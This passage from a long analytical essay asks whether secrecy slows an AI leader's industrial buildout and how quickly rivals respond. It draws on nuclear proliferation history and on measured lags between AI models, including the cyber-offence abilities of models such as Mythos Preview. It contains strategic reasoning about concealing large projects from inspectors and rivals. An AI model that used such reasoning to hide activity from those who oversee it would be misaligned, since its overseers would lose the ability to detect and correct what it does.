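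The scenario's dates imply a speed tax, though it doesn't state one. A reader worked out that the deal takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would produce superintelligence, and that the covert project seems to get there around 2044. The reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten. On those dates it takes about 14 years, which makes *f* about 0.07 and the tax about 93%. The AI Futures Project did not dispute the dates, but replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have far less of it.

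In the scenario, the covert project's speed falls by a much smaller factor than its computing. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents were doing AI research, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth of the world's research computing. If progress were proportional to computing, a year's work would take 200 years rather than 14. The scenario's numbers instead fit speed growing with roughly the square root of computing, since the square root of 200 is about 14. On that rule, a project with four times as many hidden chips would go only twice as fast. With the supplement's range for diverted computing, one year of work would take about six to 22 years, a speed tax of 83% to 96%.

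The square root is inferred from one pair of dates, so it is only a rough guide. It treats the rest of the world as a single project, although competing companies duplicate a lot of each other's research. If the covert project were instead compared with a single company that had a fifth of the world's research computing, it would have one fortieth as much as that company, and the same 14 years would imply a steeper relation between computing and speed. Speed also depends on algorithms, and the covert project can use many improvements made by others because everyone publishes their research under the agreement. The AI Futures Project says this is one of the main reasons its plan relies on adding chips rather than inventing better algorithms, since a covert project can't copy a data center the way it can copy a published method.

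This estimate assumes a verified treaty. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author helped write parts of the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan. The team gives the plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarize an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. Without a treaty, nobody has to declare chips, and a state could do secret research in its ordinary data centers with hardly any loss of speed.

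The 93% tax is therefore a poor guide to the robot-factory case. It would stretch a three-year expansion to about 42 years, which no leader would consider. The scenario does show how high the tax can go when inspectors look for the one input that a project needs most.

### What critics said about the covert project

Some objections imply that the covert project would be even slower. One critic noted that AI chips probably last about five years. If the project could not replace its chips and they all lasted exactly that long, it would finish only about 36% of a 14-year job. He also put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70% in a world strict enough to have dismantled its chip industry. He thought that a hidden AI whose owner had to build robots, more computers and drone armies would be noticed and bombed. He was less confident about a world full of legal data centers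 and robots, where the owner of a secretly built AI might seize existing machines and skip most of the conversion.

This last objection matters beyond the scenario, because concealment slows whatever the leader must build in secret. If ordinary growth has already put robots and factories in place, the leader can do more of its conversion by redirecting them.

Other critics thought concealment might slow a project much less. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau observes that the plan depends on covert projects being slower, weaker and easier to detect than legal ones, and that the treaty would lose much of its force if small clusters could train dangerous systems. A good enough algorithm would make that possible. The scenario's response is to slow algorithmic progress as much as possible, but several readers doubted that regulators could do this.

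A further objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project, is that slowing America down could be worth something to China in itself, so China might sign the agreement and run a covert project even if the project had little chance of winning. This seems right as far as it goes. A state may accept a secret project that is much slower than an open one if the agreement it is breaking also slows its rival.

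The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage while legal projects kept growing, but might gain a lot under a stricter plan in which governments shut AI development down and nobody else was making progress. A low *f* means that the hidden project is slower than it would be in the open, but whether it still wins depends on how fast its rival is moving.

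### Iraq before and after Osirak

Nuclear programs are the closest historical evidence, because building a bomb takes large plants, rare materials and years of work, and other states often want to stop it. Iraq's program is especially useful because it changed approach abruptly.

In the 1970s, Iraq bought a research reactor from France and built it openly at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. International inspectors had access, and French technicians worked there. Israel bombed the reactor, called Osirak, on June 7, 1981, shortly before it was due to start. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to show that Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to make a weapon before the attack, but had no organized weapons program until it started one in secret afterward.

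In September 1981 Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar went on to lead the work. Over the next decade the staff grew from a few hundred people to several thousand. They worked on enriching uranium, chiefly by electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets separate the lighter atoms needed for a bomb. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then largely abandoned it because it needs so much electricity and labor. It appealed to Iraq because the country could make much of the equipment itself.

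Iraq also tried gas centrifuges, which are far more efficient, but it began only in 1987 and relied on German engineers and imported parts. Buying abroad was risky. In March 1990, British customs officers at Heathrow intercepted electrical components bound for Iraq that were suitable for a bomb's trigger.

The Gulf War stopped Iraq's program in January 1991, after more than nine years. By then, electromagnetic separation had produced little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as enough for a bomb. But Iraq had built or half built much of what it needed, and Braut-Hegghammer judges that it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. The secrecy had worked rather well, since inspectors after the war found a far larger program than Western governments had suspected.

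Comparing Iraq with the United States is a poor way to calculate *f*, because factors other than secrecy also slowed Iraq. The United States broke ground on its electromagnetic plant in February 1943 and had enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb about two and a half years later. Iraq had spent more than three times as long and was still far from finished. The United States was also the world's largest economy, while Iraq was fighting Iran for most of the 1980s. In her 2016 book *Unclear Physics*, Braut-Hegghammer also blames poor management and a state too weak to supervise its own scientists. Secrecy may have made these problems worse, but an open Iraqi program would have had many of them too.

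The comparison of Iraq's program before and after 1981 has a different flaw. Iraq put much more money and effort into the bomb once it hid the program, so the hidden program probably moved faster toward a weapon than the open one had. That doesn't show that hiding a program speeds it up, because *f* compares the hidden pace with the fastest open one, and Iraq's open program was not going at full speed.

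Iraq's leaders seem to have believed that concealment slowed their weapons program a lot. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, they ordered a crash program to take the highly enriched fuel from Iraq's inspected reactors and make a single bomb within months. Inspectors would have found the fuel missing at their next visit. Iraq was willing to give up secrecy for speed once it expected a war, although it didn't finish the bomb.

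### States that sprinted and states that hid

The political scientist Vipin Narang studied how states go about getting nuclear weapons in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) and the book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). Some states hedge by developing the ability to build a weapon but putting off the decision. Among those that actively pursue a bomb, Narang distinguishes sprinters, which build as fast as they can without much effort to conceal the program, from hiders, which put secrecy ahead of speed because they fear that someone will stop them. A third group works under the protection of a great power that tolerates the program, as Pakistan did in the 1980s.

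Narang's main examples of sprinters are the Soviet Union, France and China, and his main examples of hiders are Iraq, Taiwan and South Africa. Their records look like this:

| State | Strategy | Approximate dates | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Sprint | August 1945 to August 1949 | 4 years | Tested a bomb |
| France | Sprint | December 1954 to February 1960 | 5 years | Tested a bomb |
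| China | Sprint | January 1955 to October 1964 | Almost 10 years | Tested a bomb |
| South Africa | Hide | 1974 to 1979 | 5 years | Built a first device, later six weapons |
| Iraq | Hide | September 1981 to January 1991 | Over 9 years | Stopped by war |
| Taiwan | Hide | Late 1960s to January 1988 | About 20 years | Stopped by the United States |

Historians could argue for moving most of the starting dates by a year or two. The Soviet Union, for example, began serious research during the war but made it an all-out effort only after Hiroshima.

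All the sprinters succeeded, and South Africa is the only hider that Narang counts as a success. Taiwan's program ended after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear institute, defected to the United States with information about it. Libya, another hider, gave up its program in 2003, and Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007.

It is less clear that countries that hid their programs were slower. South Africa took about as long as France and half as long as China. For the countries that hid their programs and failed, the durations run only until somebody stopped them, and nobody knows when they would have finished. These cases fit either a large slowdown from hiding or a small slowdown with a high risk of being caught.

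Selection bias also affects the comparison between hiders and sprinters. States hide because they have powerful enemies and few protectors, so hiders would probably have failed more often than sprinters whatever they did. Iraq, for example, could not have sprinted safely after 1981. Narang's record is good evidence that hiding does not remove the danger that makes a state hide, but weaker evidence of how much hiding slows a state down.

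South Africa's success also depended on having little to hide. Its prime minister, John Vorster, announced the country's new enrichment process to parliament in 1970, and the construction of a plant was public knowledge. South Africa kept secret that the uranium was for bombs, but it did not have to hide the plant or build a smaller one, so it avoided most of the delay that comes from working at a smaller scale. The purpose of its test site in the Kalahari Desert was harder to disguise. After a Soviet satellite spotted the site in 1977, South Africa abandoned the test under international pressure but carried on making weapons.

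### The Manhattan Project

The American effort to build an atomic bomb is the most important counterexample to the second premise, that a secret project must be small. The Army set up the Manhattan District in August 1942 and tested a bomb only 35 months later, in July 1945. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, and it built whole towns at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, yet most of the world knew nothing about it.

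Secrecy did slow the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, enforced strict compartmentalization, so that people knew only what they needed for their own jobs. Groves thought this kept them focused, but the physicist Leo Szilard blamed the rules for a delay of more than a year. If the delay was a year, the project could have finished in 23 months, which gives an *f* of about 0.66 and a speed tax of about a third. Szilard detested the rules, though, and the real delay may have been much shorter. The project also made exceptions where compartmentalization did the most harm. At Los Alamos, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists there should be able to discuss one another's work.

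Wartime conditions limited the other delays that secrecy caused. The government was building secret military plants all over the country, so a vast guarded site with no visible product stood out less than it would have in 1935. From June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. Groves could get top priority for scarce materials, and when copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver for its magnets. The money came from military budgets that few members of Congress understood. A peacetime leader would have to buy supplies and recruit workers, usually in markets where outsiders also trade.

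The project's enemies were also poorly placed to detect it. They had no satellites, and Germany could not fly reconnaissance aircraft over Tennessee. German nuclear scientists interned in England were astonished when they heard about Hiroshima.

Even so, leaks were constant. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of people disclosing information they should have kept secret. At the lowest leak rate in Grimes's model, a project with roughly 200,000 person-years of work would have had a better than even chance of exposure if every worker had known the secret, but most did not. Compartmentalization slowed the project but let it grow to a size at which the secret would probably have come out if everyone had known it.

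The Soviet Union found out about the bomb project despite the secrecy. Its spies obtained British reports on the feasibility of a bomb in 1941. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a weapon. Later, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed information from inside Los Alamos, including details of the plutonium bomb's design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was essentially a copy of that design.

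The Manhattan Project is therefore not an example of a fast conversion hidden from every rival. It was hidden from Germany and Japan, which were fighting the United States, but not from the Soviet Union, which became the main US rival as soon as the war ended. The spying did not prevent the United States from finishing first, since the Soviet Union was fighting for survival and could not spare the industry to use what it had learned. Nor does the spying show that faster work would have been less secret, since Fuchs and Hall could have passed on the same design from a slower project.

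The second premise should therefore be narrower. A leader that has to hide the existence of a large project must usually keep it small, which slows the conversion greatly, but one that only has to hide the project's purpose can build at close to full speed while people believe in some other purpose. The war provided that other purpose in 1943. For robot factories, an ordinary industrial boom might provide it for the early doublings but not the later ones, because no known industry doubles every year for long at national scale. On this view, concealment slows the leader little at first and more as the conversion grows, so a single value of *f* for all three years will be too low for the beginning and too high for the end.

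### When secrecy helps innovation

Secrecy may even speed up some kinds of work. Secretive agencies such as the CIA have produced radical inventions, including the reconnaissance satellite, even though most research finds that openness makes organizations more innovative. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) attribute this to who gets the blame for a risky idea.

Their model has a researcher and a manager in a government agency. An innovation needs an idea, then pilot research to see whether it works, and then a decision to develop and deploy it. Pilot research can do political damage, for example through a scandal over wasted money or a fatal accident. In an open agency, the researcher can't start without the manager's knowledge, and a manager who knows about the research is responsible for it. The manager therefore turns down controversial ideas before anyone has tested them.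 In a secretive agency, the researcher can do the pilot work quietly, accept more of the personal risk and come back with evidence.

Suppose, for example, that a pilot has a 10% chance of success, and that success is worth 100 points each to the researcher and the manager. The pilot is then worth 10 points to each of them on average. If the manager approves it openly, the risk of scandal subtracts 11 points for the manager and 1 for the researcher, so the manager refuses. If the researcher runs it in secret, the risk subtracts 3 points for the manager and 9 for the researcher. The manager then comes out 7 points ahead and the researcher 1 point ahead, so the pilot goes forward.

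In the model, the researcher may use secrecy even when the researcher and manager want the same thing, because the problem is how they share the costs. The manager may also choose not to monitor the researcher, even if monitoring is free and perfect, because a manager who looked would have to take responsibility and would shut down research that might have succeeded.

Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the theory with CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite program, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to develop mind control. CORONA was approved in early 1958 and recovered its first film in August 1960, after about a dozen failures. MKULTRA included experiments on people who had not consented, and its exposure in the 1970s damaged the agency for decades. Protection from scrutiny helped both programs, so the theory predicts that secret agencies will produce both more breakthroughs and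 more disgraceful failures.

For an AI leader, this suggests that concealment might not slow early research and could even speed it up. If an open organization would never have tried an idea, its speed on that idea is effectively zero. But the secrecy in the model is mainly internal, since the researcher keeps details from a manager, not from a foreign rival. Joseph and Poznansky connect the two kinds of secrecy by pointing out that agencies restrict what their own staff know partly because spies and leakers might pass it on. A leader that hid its work from rivals might also get the benefit of internal secrecy, along with the drawback of divided knowledge.

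The benefit of secrecy mostly ends with the pilot phase. Joseph and Poznansky say that secrecy matters most while researchers are building prototypes or running early tests, and that even secretive agencies may share information more widely later to refine their projects. By the time an agency decides on deployment, the manager has seen the evidence and must take responsibility anyway. Shifting the burden to a researcher can't help once the main obstacles are steel, electricity and labor.

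The U-2 spy plane, which Joseph and Poznansky also discuss, fits this pattern. Lockheed flew it in August 1955, about eight months after President Eisenhower approved the program, and having a small, secret team probably helped. But the first order was for only about 20 aircraft. A leader that wants thousands of robot factories has to repeat the production stage many times, and each repetition needs suppliers and workers who had no part in the invention. Secrecy might help the leader get its robot-factory AI sooner, which would lengthen its AI lead, but it would not speed up building the factories.

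## How quickly rivals react

The third premise is that rivals who detect a conversion can respond in time to matter. In the robot-factory case, the rival took 18 months to react: six to recognize the conversion, three to decide on a response and nine to carry it out.

How a rival's reaction time divides between deciding and acting depends on the response. A rival that imitates the leader needs nobody else's agreement, but it has to build what the leader built, so execution takes most of the time. An air strike uses existing forces, so most of the delay comes before the order to attack. Economic denial, such as export controls, takes legal effect quickly but hurts the leader only as it uses up its stocks and fails to find other suppliers. A coalition is slow to form because several governments have to decide, but it can strengthen the other responses.

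The table gives approximate times for five historical reactions, counted from the first visible sign.

| Event | Response | Recognition | Decision | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain begins HMS *Dreadnought*, 1905 | Germany builds a comparable ship | Up to 4 months | 4 months | 40 months | 4 years |
| The United States bombs Hiroshima, 1945 | The Soviet Union builds a bomb | None needed | 2 weeks | 4 years | 4 years |
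| The Soviet Union tests a bomb, 1949 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb | Under 1 month | 4 months | 33 months | 3 years |
| Soviet missiles reach Cuba, 1962 | The United States blockades the island | 5 weeks | 1 week | 2 days | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Syria begins a reactor, about 2001 | Israel bombs it | 6 years | 6 months | 1 night | Over 6 years |

### Imitation: the Dreadnought and the atomic bomb

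HMS *Dreadnought* was a British battleship with ten heavy guns of a single size and steam turbines that made it faster than any other battleship. Its builders laid the keel in October 1905. British battleships usually took about three years to build, but the navy had this one in service after 14 months, partly because it gathered materials in advance and took gun mountings meant for two other ships.

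King Edward VII launched the ship in public in February 1906, so German planners knew about it by then at the latest. Germany ordered its first comparable battleship, the *Nassau*, at the end of May. Workers laid its keel in July 1907, and it entered service in October 1909, by which time Britain had four battleships of the new type. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that larger warships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, and it didn't finish until 1914.

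Britain was only slightly ahead in ideas. German designers were already considering ships with only heavy guns, and the United States and Japan had started planning their own. But the *Dreadnought* entered service almost three years before Germany's *Nassau*, mostly because Britain could build so quickly.

The Soviet Union also took four years to imitate the American atomic bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government set up a committee with sweeping powers to build one. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium started in June 1948, and the first bomb test was on August 29, 1949. The reaction time was eight years if measured from the first spy reports in 1941.

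In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. The stolen design helped less than one might expect because the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium ore and build reactors.

The American response to the Soviet test shows how quickly a prepared state can recognize a rival's advance. Five days after the explosion, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. President Truman announced the test on September 23, 1949, and decided on January 31, 1950, after a fierce debate among his advisers, to pursue a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. Recognition and decision took five of the 38 months between the Soviet test and the American one.

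These cases suggest that rivals respond to a visible lead by building, but take years to do it even when they have the design and plenty of motivation. In the robot-factory case, rivals who took four years to copy the leader would finish after the leader had completed its three-year expansion.

### Export controls and coalitions

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that met the new rules, and the government did not restrict those chips until October 2023. The United States also needed help from Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. Japan's restrictions took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, so the coalition took nearly a year to put together, even though the three governments were already close partners.

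Military coalitions have sometimes taken longer. In 1898 and 1900, Germany passed laws to build a large navy. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, partly because of Germany's growing power.

Denial can also spur the target to replace what it has lost. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but pushed China into a national effort to make its own chips. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. A rival that relies on denial may get a quick effect that fades, which would be enough against a three-year conversion but perhaps not against a longer one.

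### Attack: Syria's reactor

Syria began building a nuclear reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts noticed the building but could not tell what it was for. In March 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside the building that made its purpose clear.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site, but Bush declined in July. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. Israel carried out the bombing on its own on September 6. The two governments had much the same evidence, but only Israel, which felt more directly threatened, used force.

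Recognition took up more than nine tenths of the total delay. Once Israel had identified the Syrian reactor, it needed only six months to strike. A rival with suitable aircraft and a willingness to use them can therefore respond much faster than one that has to build something first. A successful strike does not guarantee a lasting effect, however. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but Iraq started a larger, hidden program after Israel bombed Osirak.

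Sabotage can take much longer than a strike. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. According to the journalist David Sanger, the United States began planning a cyberattack on it in 2006. The resulting computer worm, Stuxnet, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges, mostly around the end of 2009, more than seven years after the group revealed the plant. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

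### North Korea: detected but not stopped

American satellites spotted a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, in North Korea, in the early 1980s. It began operating in 1986. In 1992 international inspectors found evidence that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared.

By June 1994 the Clinton administration was considering an air strike on Yongbyon. American officials thought North Korea might respond by shelling Seoul, which is within range of artillery near the border, and that the resulting war could kill hundreds of thousands of people. They negotiated instead, and that October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons.

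The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a bomb on October 9, 2006, more than two decades after satellites first detected the reactor. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, too late to keep North Korea from getting a bomb.

Detection led to a freeze that probably delayed the bomb by several years but did not stop the program. Every option strong enough to stop it looked worse than waiting. The United States had faced a similar choice in 1963 and 1964, when officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it.

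A leader should therefore care less about the chance of detection than about the chance of an effective response, which is

*P* = *r* × *d* × *e*

where *r* is the chance that a rival recognizes the conversion in time, *d* the chance that it then decides to act, and *e* the chance that the action works before the conversion is complete. If each is 70%, *P* is 34%. If fear of retaliation cuts *d* to 20%, *P* falls to 10%. Hiding reduces only *r*. A leader that accepts a large speed tax to hide may be paying to avoid a response that would probably not have come.

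This reasoning applies best to attack and denial, which require a government to accept serious risks or losses. Imitation is easier to agree on, since building your own battleships or AI rarely provokes a war immediately. Its *d* is probably close to 100%, and the main uncertainty is whether the rival can build quickly enough.

### How often recognition goes wrong

The American detection of the first Soviet nuclear test makes recognition seem more reliable than it is. The United States recognized the explosion within days but had not expected it. Houghton (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives* that American intelligence agencies thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. General Groves predicted that it would take 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement.

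In *Misunderestimation* (2006), the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount describe how the United States overestimated the progress of some foreign nuclear programs and underestimated that of others. American agencies missed most of Iraq's program before 1991, for example, and then wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding it. Because the errors go both ways, a rival can't correct for them by assuming that every program is further along than it looks.

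China's first nuclear test shows how analysts can see a project and still misjudge its progress. In August 1964, American analysts knew from satellite images that a test site in western China was nearly ready. But they estimated that China probably would not test a bomb until after the end of the year, because they did not think it had enough material for one. China tested a bomb on October 16, using enriched uranium that the analysts had not known it could produce in time.

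Estimates of North Korea's missile progress may have been wrong in the same direction. The political science site Good Authority discusses a New York Times report that officials told President Trump he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a nuclear-armed missile that could hit an American city. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, less than six months after he took office, though a missile test does not prove that the warhead would work.

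*Intelligence Study on Failed Prediction of Nuclear Programs*, a thesis on the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean tests, found different failures in each case, so there is no single flaw to fix. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton attributes the difference between good American intelligence on Germany's wartime program and poor intelligence on the Soviet one to how centralized the work was. Groves controlled the effort against Germany. That explanation would not help much with China in 1964, when analysts did not know what a particular plant could produce.

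Rivals in AI may be closer behind than expected, as the Soviets were with the bomb. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Chinese and Japanese models closed in on American ones in 2026 faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

### How far behind AI rivals are

Several groups have measured how long a rival takes to match a leading AI model. They find the first leading model that performed as well as the rival's newest one, then count the months between the two releases. Many of these comparisons involve *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading American models are closed, meaning users can access them only through the developer.

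Estimates of how far rivals lag vary widely. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was only about two months behind. CAISI included private tests that developers could not have trained their models on. On one, which involved rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%.

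*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. A rival's true lag is probably closer to the private-test figures, since a model that does well only on familiar tests would be less useful for designing factories.

More recent models have tended to trail by less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through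 most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a somewhat longer gap for a later model, GLM-5.3.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest gap, 64 days. That is the time between Anthropic's release of a model and November 4, when the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it. Moonshot had already offered K3.1 Pro online on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the lag to first public use was only 52 days.

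| Model | Ability | Measured by | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | General | Raschka | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Raschka | 64 days |

Commentators disagreed about how far behind the U.S. Kimi K3 was when Moonshot released it in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that it had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and probably six. He added that the months had become "denser" because AI was improving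 more in each one. A lag that stays at six months can therefore mean a growing difference in capability.

Nearly all of these estimates fall between two and eight months. None of them measures catch-up time, which is how long a rival would take without any news of the leader, because the developers in the table could read about the leading models and, in many cases, use them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training their models on millions of exchanges with its Claude models, a practice called *distillation*. Chan accepts that distillation is a serious problem but thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent. He also thinks Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own.

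A leader that kept its model secret would deny rivals this help and might stay ahead for longer. How much longer is hard to say, because the measured lags compare public releases, and Raschka notes that laboratories may reach the same scores earlier with private models.

### The Mythos Preview disclosure

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 offers a rare chance to see how quickly rivals react to a sudden lead. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic allowed outside access only through Project Glasswing, which helped selected companies secure their systems.

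Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests of hacking ability and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The clearest improvement was in writing attacks. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, used Mythos Preview, it found only one minor flaw.

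A model that is seven months ahead of a trend may have a smaller lead over its nearest rival. Only 16 days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI put about three months ahead of the same trend. In CAISI's results, the stronger model depended on the test. Mythos Preview scored 57% to GPT-5.5's 41% on a test of how far a model can develop an attack, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles, with 71% to 66%.

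Chinese developers took longer. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company's network that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulation in one of ten attempts. It finished 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models finished 28.5. It also failed to write an attack of the most serious kind in any of 41 cases, while the best models succeeded in about half.

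Judging by Raschka's scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the Mythos class, in general ability about seven months after the April announcement. OpenAI had meanwhile moved well past the original test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a better-defended network in every completed run. So one American rival was close within weeks, while Chinese rivals took three to seven months, depending on which ability is compared and what standard is used.

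Companies that could use the model to defend themselves reacted fastest. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. Some of that rise probably came from a surge in spending, not just the model's ability, since Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits.

Governments responded within about three months, mostly with tests, warnings and restrictions. In April, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In June, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within days of their launch, and Anthropic temporarily shut off access for everyone. By about the end of that month, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses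 was months rather than years away.

These measures were quick because they used existing institutions and, for the export controls, because one company could switch off the product. They were also incomplete. The White House later introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly did not cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

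In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026), Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues expected China to have an equivalent model within months and saw Beijing becoming more interested in regulating its own models. They also described growing calls in the United States to crack down on distillation and limit Chinese access to American computing. But they thought a shared fear of cyberattacks might push the two governments toward common rules for releasing models, so one disclosure could prompt both rivalry and cooperation.

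The case is strong evidence that rivals react quickly to an announced lead, but Anthropic did the recognition for everyone by publishing the results.

### Why a model is easier to match than an industrial buildout

A rival that wants to match a better model can usually start with equipment it already has, by redirecting chips from other work. It can also copy published methods, hire people who know the field and, if the better model is public, learn from its answers. Once the rival has built its own model, it can copy it onto as many machines as are available. If another developer releases suitable weights, the rival can download them and skip most of the work.

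A company can also combine other developers' models, a shortcut that has no equivalent for factories. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, launched a system that switches between publicly available models, and the company says this system can match Mythos.

Rivals can take much longer to catch up in physical industries such as chipmaking. Chinese models are months behind American ones, but China's two largest chip manufacturers date from the 1990s and 2000, and the country still can't make the most advanced chips in large volumes at a reasonable cost. According to Chan, a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the machine that China most needs and can't buy, but commercial use is probably years away. Goujon and colleagues rate China and a bloc of wealthy democracies as level in AI models, but find that the bloc dominates in semiconductors and cloud computing.

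However, expanding a known technology can be much faster than mastering a new one. Chan cites plans by Chinese manufacturers to increase advanced chip production fivefold in one to two years. If they succeed, output will double every five to ten months. That is faster than the leader's robot factories in the earlier example, although the manufacturers are starting from a small base.

How quickly a rival can copy an industrial advance depends on what it can already make. An AI lead of a few months is worth most when the leader also has the industry to use it. China dominates the supply of magnets and batteries, and Chan thinks American robotics firms may struggle to expand production as quickly as Chinese ones. If an American company had better AI for robot factories and China matched it six months later, China might still build the robots faster. If China first had to develop a new generation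 of chipmaking machines, it would need far longer than six months to catch up.

### Whether AI advisers would shorten decisions

Rivals would have AI too, and could use it to react faster. AI could help greatly with recognition, because it could search images, shipping records and purchases that no human staff would have time to examine. Combining more evidence strengthens the signal, so a rival can recognize a conversion sooner without accepting more false alarms. The rival would still have to wait for the evidence to appear. Better analysis in 1964, for example, would not necessarily have revealed what China's uranium plant was producing.

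Faster analysis speeds up recognition and decision but not execution, so it shortens the total reaction time by a smaller proportion. Suppose AI advisers halve the time a rival needs for recognition and decision in the robot-factory case. Recognition falls from six months to three and the decision from three months to one and a half, but execution still takes nine. The total falls from 18 months to 13.5, a saving of a quarter. To halve the total, the rival would also have to carry out its response twice as fast. Even an instant decision, with no other speedup, would save only three months.

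The North Korean case also suggests that the main obstacle to a decision was a lack of good options rather than a lack of advice. American officials understood their choices in 1994 well enough, but disliked all of them. An AI adviser might find a better option or estimate the risk of war more accurately, but Seoul would still be within artillery range. When bargaining between allies causes the delay, AI advice would shorten it only if every government trusted that advice, even when another country built the system.

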